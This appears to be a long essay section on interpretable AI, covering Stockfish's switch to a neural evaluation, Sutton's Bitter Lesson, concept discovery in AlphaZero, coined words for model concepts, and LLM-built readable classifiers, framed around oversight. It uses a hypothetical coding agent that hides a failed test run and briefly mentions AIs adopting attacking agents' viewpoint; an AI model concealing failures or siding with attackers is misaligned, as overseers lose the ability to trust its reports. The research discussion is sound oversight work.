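Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the network in August 2020. NNUE stands for efficiently updatable neural network. Its inputs were basic facts about where the pieces stand and did not include king safety or mobility. A typical move changes few of these inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network and can run it quickly on an ordinary processor.

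The network learned to predict, from the position alone, the scores that a search of moderate depth had given to millions of positions. The first networks presumably learned from searches that used the hand-written evaluation they later replaced, so its named concepts would have influenced their training. The Stockfish developers train recent networks on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, an engine built around a neural network.

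Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the available points.

| Change | Date | Effect on strength |
|---|---|---|
| Network joins the code | 6 August 2020 | +93 Elo in fast games, +89 in slower ones |
| Stockfish 12 uses it by default | September 2020 | about +130 over Stockfish 11 |
| Developers delete the readable terms | July 2023 | about −2 |
| Stockfish 16.1, first release without them | February 2024 | up to +27 over its predecessor |
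| Human-designed "threat inputs" join the network | November 2025 | about +14 in one test |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | up to +44 over Stockfish 18 |

The gain of 93 Elo comes from 60,000 games, of which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, gives the 130-point estimate for the whole release, which included other tuning. The engine got stronger even though the network typically halves the number of positions it can search per second, according to wiki text copied in *SF wiki exploration*.

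*Stockfish NNUE* describes a hybrid that the developers used for a while, in which the network scored fairly balanced positions and the old evaluation scored the rest, which saved time. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons for dropping the old evaluation. They had hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but they hadn't, and it still took up about a quarter of the program. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo. The project's wiki dates the removal to August 2023, but Soszynski (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, was already discussing it with other users in mid-July.

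The Stockfish wiki page *Syzygy tablebases* puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network that replaced it. With that lead, the network would take about 81% of the points, compared with 63% for the first network. The gap widened a great deal in three years, but the developers had frozen the old evaluation while they kept improving the network. Nobody knows how much three more years of work on the readable terms would have narrowed it. A language model with a fixed concept library could fall behind in the same way, even if its disadvantage were small at first.

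The score also changed meaning. It had long been an estimate in pawns, but users were seeing +5 in positions that looked like difficult, marginal wins. Kaufman (2024) explains that since version 15.1, +1.00 has meant that White can expect to win half the games from that position. The developers changed the name because the number no longer matched it. That was sensible for chess players, since a chance of winning is easy to understand, but it would be less reassuring to rename a concept called "concealment" for the same reason.

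### Search and threats

Stockfish still relies on some parts that people designed. It chooses moves by alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the engine has found a move that leaves it half a pawn ahead against the best defence. If it then finds that one reply to a second move would leave it a pawn behind, it can reject the second move without examining any other replies. The Chess Programming Wiki lists many similar methods for deciding what to examine and in what order, and the developers continue to refine the search by hand.

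A human concept, threats, also returned to the evaluation. "Threats" had been a term in the old printout. *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (sscg13, 2025) describes threat inputs, which encode which pieces attack which others. They took more than half a year to develop, with a discussion of over 11,000 messages. VandeVondele released Stockfish 19 on 5 September 2026 (*Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*). It dropped redundant threat features and added new ones for pairs of pawns.

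These inputs help the engine play, but they don't restore the old explanation. A person can know that the network received the fact "bishop attacks rook" without knowing how much it changed the score, because the fact, unlike a value in a concept bottleneck, still passes through layers that combine it with everything else.

### Sutton's argument

In 2019, the year before Stockfish added its neural network, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton made a general case against built-in knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson*. His argument draws on 70 years of AI research and has roughly five premises.

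1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within a little longer than a typical research project.
2. Building in human knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to use more computation.
4. Search and learning seem to keep improving however much computation they get.
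5. The contents of minds are endlessly complex, so simple human descriptions of them will always be inadequate.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton concludes that researchers should build only methods for discovering things into AI systems, and leave out what people have already discovered.

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges and generalized cylinders, but modern networks build in little beyond convolution, which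 applies the same small filter across the whole image.

Stockfish's history supports the general conclusion of this argument better than its details. *Giraffe* reported in 2015 that almost all gains among the top engines came from better evaluations, which people were then writing largely by hand. Human knowledge was therefore still improving engines 18 years after Kasparov's defeat. The learned evaluation that later beat the hand-written terms did so while searching fewer positions, so the improvement came from learning rather than raw search. The developers hoped the old code would feed into the new system, but that hope went unfulfilled for three years.

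Rejecting hand-specified concepts because they perform worse also requires the premise that performance is the aim. Sutton takes it as the aim, which is reasonable for a chess engine. Stockfish's hand-specified terms were meant to help it win, and the developers had little reason to keep them once they stopped helping. A concept layer for oversight has a different purpose, so Sutton's essay is better read as a forecast of how much performance the layer will lose than as a reason not to have one.

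### Brooks and later replies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that AI systems still rely on human knowledge, but people now supply it in different ways. They designed convolutional networks to recognize an object as the same wherever it appears in an image. They also choose architectures, assemble training sets and write labels. Brooks would compare everything each approach requires, including human ingenuity, computing and electricity. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) concludes from this that nobody ever sees pure search and learning succeed.

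Stockfish's hand-designed search and its threat inputs support his point. His objection that Moore's law is slowing has fared less well as a prediction about the most capable systems, because developers bought more chips and used far more computation anyway. He was right that only very large companies could afford to do this.

Brooks also gives a reason why human concepts might help performance. He describes a network that misread a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. People know stop signs are red, and he blames the error on the network's lack of a built-in way to recognise an object's colour under different lighting. The bird bottleneck did better on changed backgrounds, which gives this some support.

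A commenter on Brooks's post writes that the trick is to encode knowledge so that it rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that it isn't obvious how to do this. Convolution comes close to meeting this standard, since a heron's identity doesn't depend on where it appears in a photograph. A list of 112 bird features falls short because the correct answer may depend on a feature nobody listed.

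DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale has kept winning but asks for which range of problems this holds. He suggests that tools for problems outside that range may yield "a new and different Bitter Lesson". Legibility could be one of those problems, because more computation improves whatever a developer can score, and nobody has a good score for whether a reader has understood a decision correctly.

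### Three kinds of concept layer

Sutton's argument applies most strongly to a list of concepts that experts write by hand, as in the bird classifier and the old Stockfish, because the list doesn't grow when the developer buys more computation. It doesn't apply to tasks that people define through the concepts themselves, such as grading arthritis from knee X-rays. A lender that has to apply written rules is in a similar position, since an otherwise better answer would be wrong if it ignored the rules. Chess is different because checkmate doesn't depend on anyone's theory of king safety.

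A list that a model extracts from data, such as the Atlas library in Steerling-8B, is harder to judge. Sutton wants the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us", and Atlas largely meets that demand. A developer with more computation could process more documents and get a longer list. But the library still contains what people have already written about, and Steerling-8B's developers fixed it before training began. Brooks would add that human judgement has moved into the text, the labelling model and its instructions. Sutton's argument therefore counts more against freezing the list than against extracting it. A developer could repeat the extraction for each new model, but that would make it harder for an auditor to compare models.

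The third option is an empty structure whose contents the model learns, such as Steerling-8B's unknown concepts or the adapters of Ranjbar and colleagues. This comes closest to what Sutton recommends, because people specify only the form. His criticism may still partly apply, because he also warns against simple ways of thinking about the contents of minds, and a sum of a few active concepts could be one. If a decision depends on how concepts relate to one another, a sum may represent it badly no matter how many concepts the model can learn.

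With an empty structure, people also have to name the slots after training, and those names can be wrong, as auditors found with many of the adapters' names. Some slots may hold ideas that people have no name for, as researchers have found in a chess network. Specifying less in advance should make the layer reduce capability less, but it leaves more work for whoever has to interpret the layer.

Combining named concepts with learned slots, as Steerling-8B does, seems the most sensible response to Sutton. The named concepts cover what overseers already know they want to see, and the learned slots capture much of what a fixed list would omit. But overseers have to watch how much of the prediction moves into the learned slots as the model grows, because the Stockfish developers' experience suggests that the named concepts could end up contributing very little to it.

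### When lost capability is worth it

An engine can lose 250 Elo and still be extremely strong. In the thread where Pope posted his printout, op12no2 observed that the best engines already played better than the best humans. Stockfish still used its readable evaluation then, so people already had a superhuman opponent that could print a breakdown of each position. The loss mattered to people who wanted the strongest engine in the world.

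Chess developers can also accept an opaque evaluation because they can test it thoroughly. Each game has a clear result, and they can play 100,000 more before adopting a change. If the network gives a position a good score for a bad reason, the engine will eventually lose games, but those losses hurt nobody. The coding agent that hides a failed run is a harder case because its tests may pass and the damage may come later.

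Suppose such an agent earns a company $100 million a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident, for an expected damage of $10 million a year. A readable layer reduces the agent's earnings by 2%, or $2 million, but lets reviewers prevent half of the accidents, which saves $5 million, so the layer is worth having. But if the company would pay only a fifth of the damage, with outsiders bearing the rest, it would save only $1 million. That is less than the $2 million it loses in earnings, so it does better without the layer. A competitive market can therefore eliminate a measure that is worth its cost overall. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the layer really helping reviewers, which is the assumption with the least evidence.

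The Stockfish developers kept the readable evaluation for three years after they had a better one. By the end, the case for deleting it was that it made up a quarter of the code and contributed 2 Elo. A company that judges a concept layer only by benchmark scores could make the same case for deleting it, so a developer or regulator who wants to keep the layer would have to make legibility a condition of release.

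## AlphaZero and concepts outside the human vocabulary

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It had no human games to learn from and no human-written concepts in its evaluation, such as those Stockfish's developers deleted. It became stronger than any human player and may have learned useful ideas that people have no words for.

Suppose a developer rebuilt AlphaZero with a strict bottleneck of familiar terms such as material, king safety and space. Leaving out an idea would weaken the program's play, unless the program encoded the idea under another label, perhaps as an odd value for "space", which would make that label inaccurate.

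How much this matters depends on how many such ideas there are and whether people can learn them. Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read accurately from the trained network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best chess players.

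### Finding a concept by comparing plans

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how play might continue. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in the network's activations at one layer. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines its search had rated as worse. They looked for the v with the smallest total size of entries that satisfies

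v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. Keeping the entries small pushes most of them to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. (In practice the left side has to be larger by some margin, because a v made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the formula as written.) If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.

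Suppose the layer had only three numbers, with the values (5, 2, 1) on the chosen line and (3, 2, 4) on a rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) qualifies because it scores 5 on the chosen line and 3 on the rejected one. The direction (0, 0, −1) also qualifies, with scores of −1 and −4. A second rejected line with the values (2, 2, 0) rules out (0, 0, −1), which scores 0 there, but not (1, 0, 0), which scores 2. The researchers narrowed the possibilities by using many rejected lines that branched off at different moves.

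The method does not require anyone to specify the concept in advance. It can miss concepts that do not correspond to a single direction, and it looks for one concept behind each plan when there may be several.

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, chose different moves. Ideas that separate two strong versions are likely to be ones the program learned late. The researchers used two layers in which positions from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than positions from grandmasters' games. In one layer, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for the grandmasters, out of a possible 16,384. The researchers take the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas missing from human games, but it is a weak sign because the counts don't show which dimensions the two sets of games share.

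### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

The researchers tested whether each direction found this way could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, and 97.6% of them failed. For each direction, they collected prototypes, which are positions where that direction separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The earlier version picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it to match the finished program's moves on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the others.

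They also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control. The student learned the concept much faster from prototypes. After fifty passes through a small set of them, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But the student taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may have been better for teaching chess in general, as well as for teaching the concept.

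The novelty test checked whether a concept could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. The researchers extracted the main directions in the activations for each set of games and reconstructed v from the first k of them. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

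"Novel" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could pass.

### Four grandmasters before and after study

The four grandmasters all hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

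| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

Every player improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes that follow this pattern and add up to 11 can't have a standard error below about 0.32. At 0.32 the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers could not release individual answers for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check the calculation. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

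A larger problem is that the human part of the study had no control group. The student network was compared with one that learned from random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions or took the second test without studying. Some of the improvement could come from practice, or from an easier second set of puzzles, since four per concept is too few for random assignment to even out the difficulty. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with experts who routinely look for unobvious ideas. However, these experts had just missed three-quarters of the puzzles, so even a general hint about what AlphaZero's moves are like could have helped them a lot. A future study could teach each player some concepts from prototypes and use random AlphaZero positions for the other concepts,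 so that each player served as their own control.

The gain shows that the players got better at predicting AlphaZero's choices in positions they had not seen, but not that they learned the same concept the network uses or that they would win more games.

One pair of puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell. In the first, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight later on. Without that weakness, White would be losing. In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to gain space.

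The method assigns both plans to the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe it as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they concede that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. The player may have learned something that nobody in the study could put into words, or may just have become more willing to consider quiet moves.

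### Coining words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new idea sound like an old one, which is partly why they taught by example. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words instead. They discuss a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and named for sentiment because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word for what the neuron detects would remind people that what it detects probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

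Neutral labels such as "concept 23" would also suit Steerling-8B's unknown concepts, because a familiar name can make a slot seem better understood than it is. But a reader learns nothing from a neutral label until someone has studied the slot. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data are pairs of answers, one that fits the concept the word is meant to express and one that doesn't. In one experiment, Gemma, a language model from Google, scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word for whatever distinguished its highest-scored answers from its lowest-scored ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked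 for one that was extremely *not* "good", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. On average, Gemma scored the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" answers 3.2. The difference is small, but the refusal is consistent with Gemma's scoring, since refusals were often among its lowest-scored answers.

In a larger follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven kinds of answer and asked the model what each word meant. They then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. In the scores below, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

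| Kind of answer | New word | Model's long description | First synonym it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words and most of the long descriptions worked well. But the researchers had made the training examples by instructing another model in plain English, for example to flatter the user. The test therefore shows that a model can often describe a behaviour people already had words for, but not whether it could describe an idea people lack. No human participant had to learn anything from the descriptions either.

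Some of the model's explanations were also misleading to people. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The word also worked on Gemini, another Google model, cutting its median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

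This is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another's concept names. A judge model that shares the odd meaning of "lack" could approve a label that would mislead a human reader. Coined words have the opposite problem, because other models may not understand them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that replacing one word with a recent coinage of similar meaning nearly halved average machine translation performance.

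### Whether familiar words are enough

One objection is that people rarely need new words because they can describe a concept at length using existing ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that it may be possible to describe any concept this way, but argue that the description could be too cumbersome to use. People who had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one would find it hard to explain what a houseboat is.

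The chess results give the objection some support. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's ideas often combine familiar principles in unfamiliar ways, and they found links between the concept in the two puzzles and known ones such as space and recapturing pieces. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that models in general converge on concepts people can understand. Its examples include Evo 2, a genomics model whose activations reveal a species' place on the tree of life, and language models that represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Few people would have guessed that a model adds this way, but ordinary words like "helix" and "rotation" can describe it. Goodfire also expects scientific models to contain ideas beyond current human understanding, but its evidence so far mostly involves familiar ones. Biologists, for example, already had a tree of life to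 compare with Evo 2's.

The two positions are easier to reconcile in a concept layer than they sound. A reviewer could read a page-long definition once and afterwards see only a short label, as lawyers do with defined terms in a contract. The definition would have to be accurate enough for the reviewer to recognise new cases, and nobody has written such a definition for the concept behind the two chess puzzles.

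Even if every concept were accurately defined, there might be too many to learn. In the grandmaster study, each concept took 12 puzzle viewings across the three phases. If a reviewer needed 12 five-minute examples to learn each of Steerling-8B's roughly 100,000 unknown concepts, learning them all would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. A team could divide them up, but a single prediction can use up to 128 of them, so it might take several people together to understand its explanation. A developer would have to choose which concepts to teach, ideally those that most affect the most important decisions.

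A single concept could also be too large for people to learn. If it depends on hundreds of interacting conditions, people might be able to look up its definition but not apply it. None of these studies shows how common such concepts are. The grandmaster study is weak evidence on this because it filtered out any concept that a student network couldn't learn from examples.

### Learning a concept or only checking its results

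Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran a much larger teaching experiment, with the comparison group that the chess study lacked. Their 1,155 participants chose ten moves through networks whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. Each population had five generations of eight players, and from the second generation on, each player chose someone in the previous generation to learn from. Fifteen populations were entirely human, while in the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were machines trained on 1,000 networks.

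In the human-only populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In the mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of the 15 it survived in every later generation, even after the machines had gone. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation of the mixed populations described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the human-only ones. This is good evidence that people can learn and pass on something a machine discovered. But the strategy fits in one sentence, so it is much easier to teach than the idea behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

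Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaZero with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. AlphaFold's discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. Scientists can compare a predicted shape with a laboratory measurement, so they can use AlphaFold's knowledge without having learned it.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific discovery, using a scale from the AI researcher Donald Michie. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates it so well that people perform measurably better. The paper argues that the best test of an AI scientist's explanation is whether the people it teaches can solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before. It also suggests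 that the system adapt its teaching to what each person already knows.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that would suit a concept layer. A person discusses a concept with the model, which gives examples and sets quizzes to find gaps in their understanding. The person then predicts the concept's value on new cases, and the researchers compare those predictions with the model's values. In chess, a grandmaster would say whether "concept 23" is present in a new position, which checks their understanding of the concept more directly than asking them for AlphaZero's move.

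Suppose the lender adds an unnamed slot that predicts defaults better than any of its named concepts. After several years of repayments, the lender can verify that the slot works. But a loan officer who hasn't learned the concept can't explain a refusal to the applicant, or notice when a clerical error has produced the wrong value. Even a perfect record on 1,000 past loans would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and that limit would apply only to applicants like those in the record.

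If people can verify a concept only by its results, an overseer checking whether the coding agent is hiding a failed run would have to rely on testing again. A developer could show the extent of this problem by reporting both how much of a model's output depends on named concepts and how much depends on concepts whose values trained reviewers can predict on new cases.

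## Using large models to write interpretable models

A developer who can't make a large model legible could use it to build a smaller model that makes the decisions instead. For the lender, this would mean using a language model to analyze past loans and write a scoring rule short enough for a loan officer to read. The officer would need to understand only the rule. How much this helps depends on whether the rule can run without the large model, because some designs still call one for every decision.

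### Letting GPT-4 propose and score the concepts

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Text Bottleneck Models, which use GPT-4 to invent concepts and score each text on them. The system starts with no concepts and tries to add one in each of 30 rounds. Suppose it already scores restaurant reviews for food quality and atmosphere. A three-star review and a five-star review that both praise the food and atmosphere get identical scores, so the system can't tell them apart. It shows GPT-4 examples like these, and GPT-4 proposes a concept to separate them, such as menu variety. The system keeps the concept only if it improves the predictions.

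To classify a new review, GPT-4 answers a question about each concept and quotes supporting words from the review. Each answer becomes +1, 0 or −1, and a weighted sum of these gives the prediction.

| Model | Accuracy on three sentiment tasks | Accuracy on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4 with up to ten examples | 84.0% | 76.5% |
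| DeBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 71.8% |
| Naive Bayes, using word counts | 64.3% | 49.4% |

The readable model nearly matches the best opaque one on sentiment, but it trails the best model by 14 points on classifying patents and 19.5 on detecting fake news. Ludan and colleagues suggest that these tasks don't break down into independent concepts. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, which a weighted sum can't express.

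The concepts were mostly relevant, but the researchers judged 25% of them redundant and 15% too close to the task. On Yelp, adding "Customer Recommendation" sharply reduced the error, but whether a customer would recommend a restaurant is close to the star rating the model has to predict. The list of concepts also helped expose a known flaw in a dataset where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the concepts concerned only one of the two sentences, and the flaw lets a model guess the answer without comparing them.

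### Extracting a vision network's own concepts

A language model that invents concepts may choose ones that can't be inferred from the data. For skin lesions, earlier methods produced concepts such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, by researchers at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, starts instead from what an image network has already learned.

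1. A sparse autoencoder splits the trained network's internal activity into candidate concepts.
2. GPT-4.1 compares ten images that strongly activate a candidate with ten that do not, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these marks from the original network's output, and a weighted sum predicts the class from the concept layer.

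A name is only a guess about what the autoencoder found. The third step makes the name more likely to be accurate by training the new layer on images where GPT-4.1 detected the concept.

The researchers keep explanations short by limiting how many concepts account for most of a decision. They measure this as the smallest number of concepts whose contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, make up 95% of the total. The loan model at the start would score three, since its two largest contributions cover only 86%. VietNamNet, retelling an MIT News article, describes a maximum of five concepts per prediction, but five is an average in the paper, so some decisions use more.

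| Images | Concepts | Original network | New method, average of five concepts | Best earlier method at the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 278 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 2,648 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The concept layer therefore lowers accuracy by 3 to 7 points, a much smaller drop than in the earlier methods. Using GPT-4.1 cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet.

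A test with meaningless names shows why short explanations matter. The researchers replaced the bird concepts with random words and repeated the annotation and training. When explanations averaged three to five concepts, the real concepts gave higher accuracy than the random words. With ten or more, accuracy was about the same, so the classifier was relying mostly on leakage. A developer who allows longer explanations to recover accuracy could end up with concept names that no longer mean anything.

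A doctor might use the layer to correct the model's errors. In one case, the model misclassified a lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. Setting that concept to zero corrected the answer. But the doctor would have to notice the mistake by looking at the image because the network's prediction of each concept is still a black box, as the researchers concede.

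### Readable rules with unreadable inputs

Both methods end in a sum that a person can check, but an opaque model still supplies the numbers that go into it. The MIT and Milan method no longer needs GPT-4.1 after training, but the original image network has to process every new image. A Text Bottleneck Model calls GPT-4 once per concept for every text, so a lender with 30 concepts and a million applications would need 30 million calls. Sun and colleagues and *ClinStructor* (2025) both criticise this expense.

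GPT-4's reading of the text also accounts for most of the accuracy. Naive Bayes, which also adds up evidence from separate features but uses only word counts, scores 25 points lower on sentiment. As in other bottleneck models, most of the processing happens before the readable part.

People can check GPT-4's scores only as well as they can score the text themselves. Crowd workers and GPT-4 chose the same answer 82% of the time on restaurant reviews and 57% of the time on fake news. One fake news concept was whether the text could be fact-checked, and GPT-4 scored it without access to any outside source.

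Suppose GPT-4 scores "missed payments" from letters and bank statements, and gives a false score in 1% of files. An officer who rescored 100 random files would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false score. If GPT-4 gave false scores in only one file in 10,000, the chance would be 1%. Ordinary disagreements over scores would make the false ones even harder to recognise as a pattern. The supporting quotations let an officer see when GPT-4 has misread a sentence, but not when it has ignored one.

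Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the concepts with free text. A multimodal model describes an image, and a text classifier predicts the label from the description alone. The researchers call the design free of leakage by construction. It stops image features from reaching the classifier directly, but the captioning model's wording can still leak information. If the captioning model tends to write "irregular" for moles it has already classified as malignant, the text classifier can learn to rely on that hidden classification.

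*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues) uses a small language model instead of a large one to label the concepts. That should cost less, but people can't read how a small neural network judges a text either.

### Phrase tables and rule sets that run alone

A language model can also do all its work in advance. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, built a linear classifier called Aug-Linear this way. It breaks a text into short phrases and passes each phrase separately through BERT, an early language model, which turns it into a list of numbers φ. Training then finds one list of weights w, and the score of a text is

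score = β + Σ w · φ(phrase)

where β is a constant. Because BERT never sees the phrases together, each phrase always contributes the same amount. The developer can compute all the contributions once, save them in a table and remove BERT. The table can hold a positive value for "not bad" even though "not" and "bad" are both negative on their own.

Across four datasets, Aug-Linear averaged 87.7% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for a similar model built without BERT and 92.9% for BERT fine-tuned on each task. It closed almost half the gap while needing only a lookup table and addition to make predictions. When Aug-Linear handled the half of the texts where it was most confident and BERT handled the rest, accuracy was only about half a point lower than with BERT alone. This arrangement would save computing power, but it is less useful for oversight because the difficult cases would still go to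 the opaque model.

A person can easily read the table entries used in one decision, but not the whole table. A 20-word review contains 18 three-word phrases. The training data for one set of film reviews contains 108,800 different three-word phrases, and reading their values at one a second would take about 30 hours. New texts will also contain phrases missing from the table. The developer can ignore these phrases or use BERT to estimate their values, but using BERT restores some of the dependence on an opaque model.

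Singh and colleagues also made decision trees that check whether a text contains certain phrases. In the preprint *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022), GPT-3 generates up to 100 phrases similar to the one a tree would normally check for, and the method discards any that make the check less useful. The trees were less accurate than Aug-Linear but store far fewer phrases.

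Coding models can now write the whole classifier. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a system called CLIPPER in which a language model writes one rule at a time as a short Python function. It sees up to 100 examples, and a conventional program tests the rule on all the training data. If the rule applies to a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, both measured by weight, its own weight is approximately

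α = ½ ln(p / q)

With p at 0.20 and q at 0.05, α is 0.69. The program then halves the weight of the positive examples that the rule covers and doubles the weight of the negative ones, so each group's total weight becomes 0.10. The next sample therefore contains more of the examples that the rules still get wrong. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply and needs no language model.

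The table gives average error on seven tabular datasets, where each example is a row of facts such as age, income or number of past convictions.

| How the rules were found | 100 training examples | 600 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one rule at a time | 24.8% | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Language model, all rules at once | 25.4% | 24.1% | 24.2% |
| Conventional search, one rule at a time | 26.2% | 22.4% | 21.3% |

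The language model is most useful when data is scarce. It makes some use of what the columns mean, and its error with 250 examples rose by 1.1 points when the researchers replaced the names in the data with meaningless codes. A version that also received statistics from the conventional search did better than that search at every dataset size except 2,000 examples. On text, where knowledge of language matters more, CLIPPER's error with 750 examples was 16.4%, against 26.0% for the conventional search.

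The typical rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, which an auditor could read in a few minutes. One run cost about $0.04 with a small model.

Kumar and colleagues point out that METR's investigators had already used a similar approach on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for sorting the attacking agents' messages. A text pattern can be wrong, but it applies the same test to every message, whereas the AIs that read the messages tended to adopt the attackers' viewpoint.

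### Programs found by search

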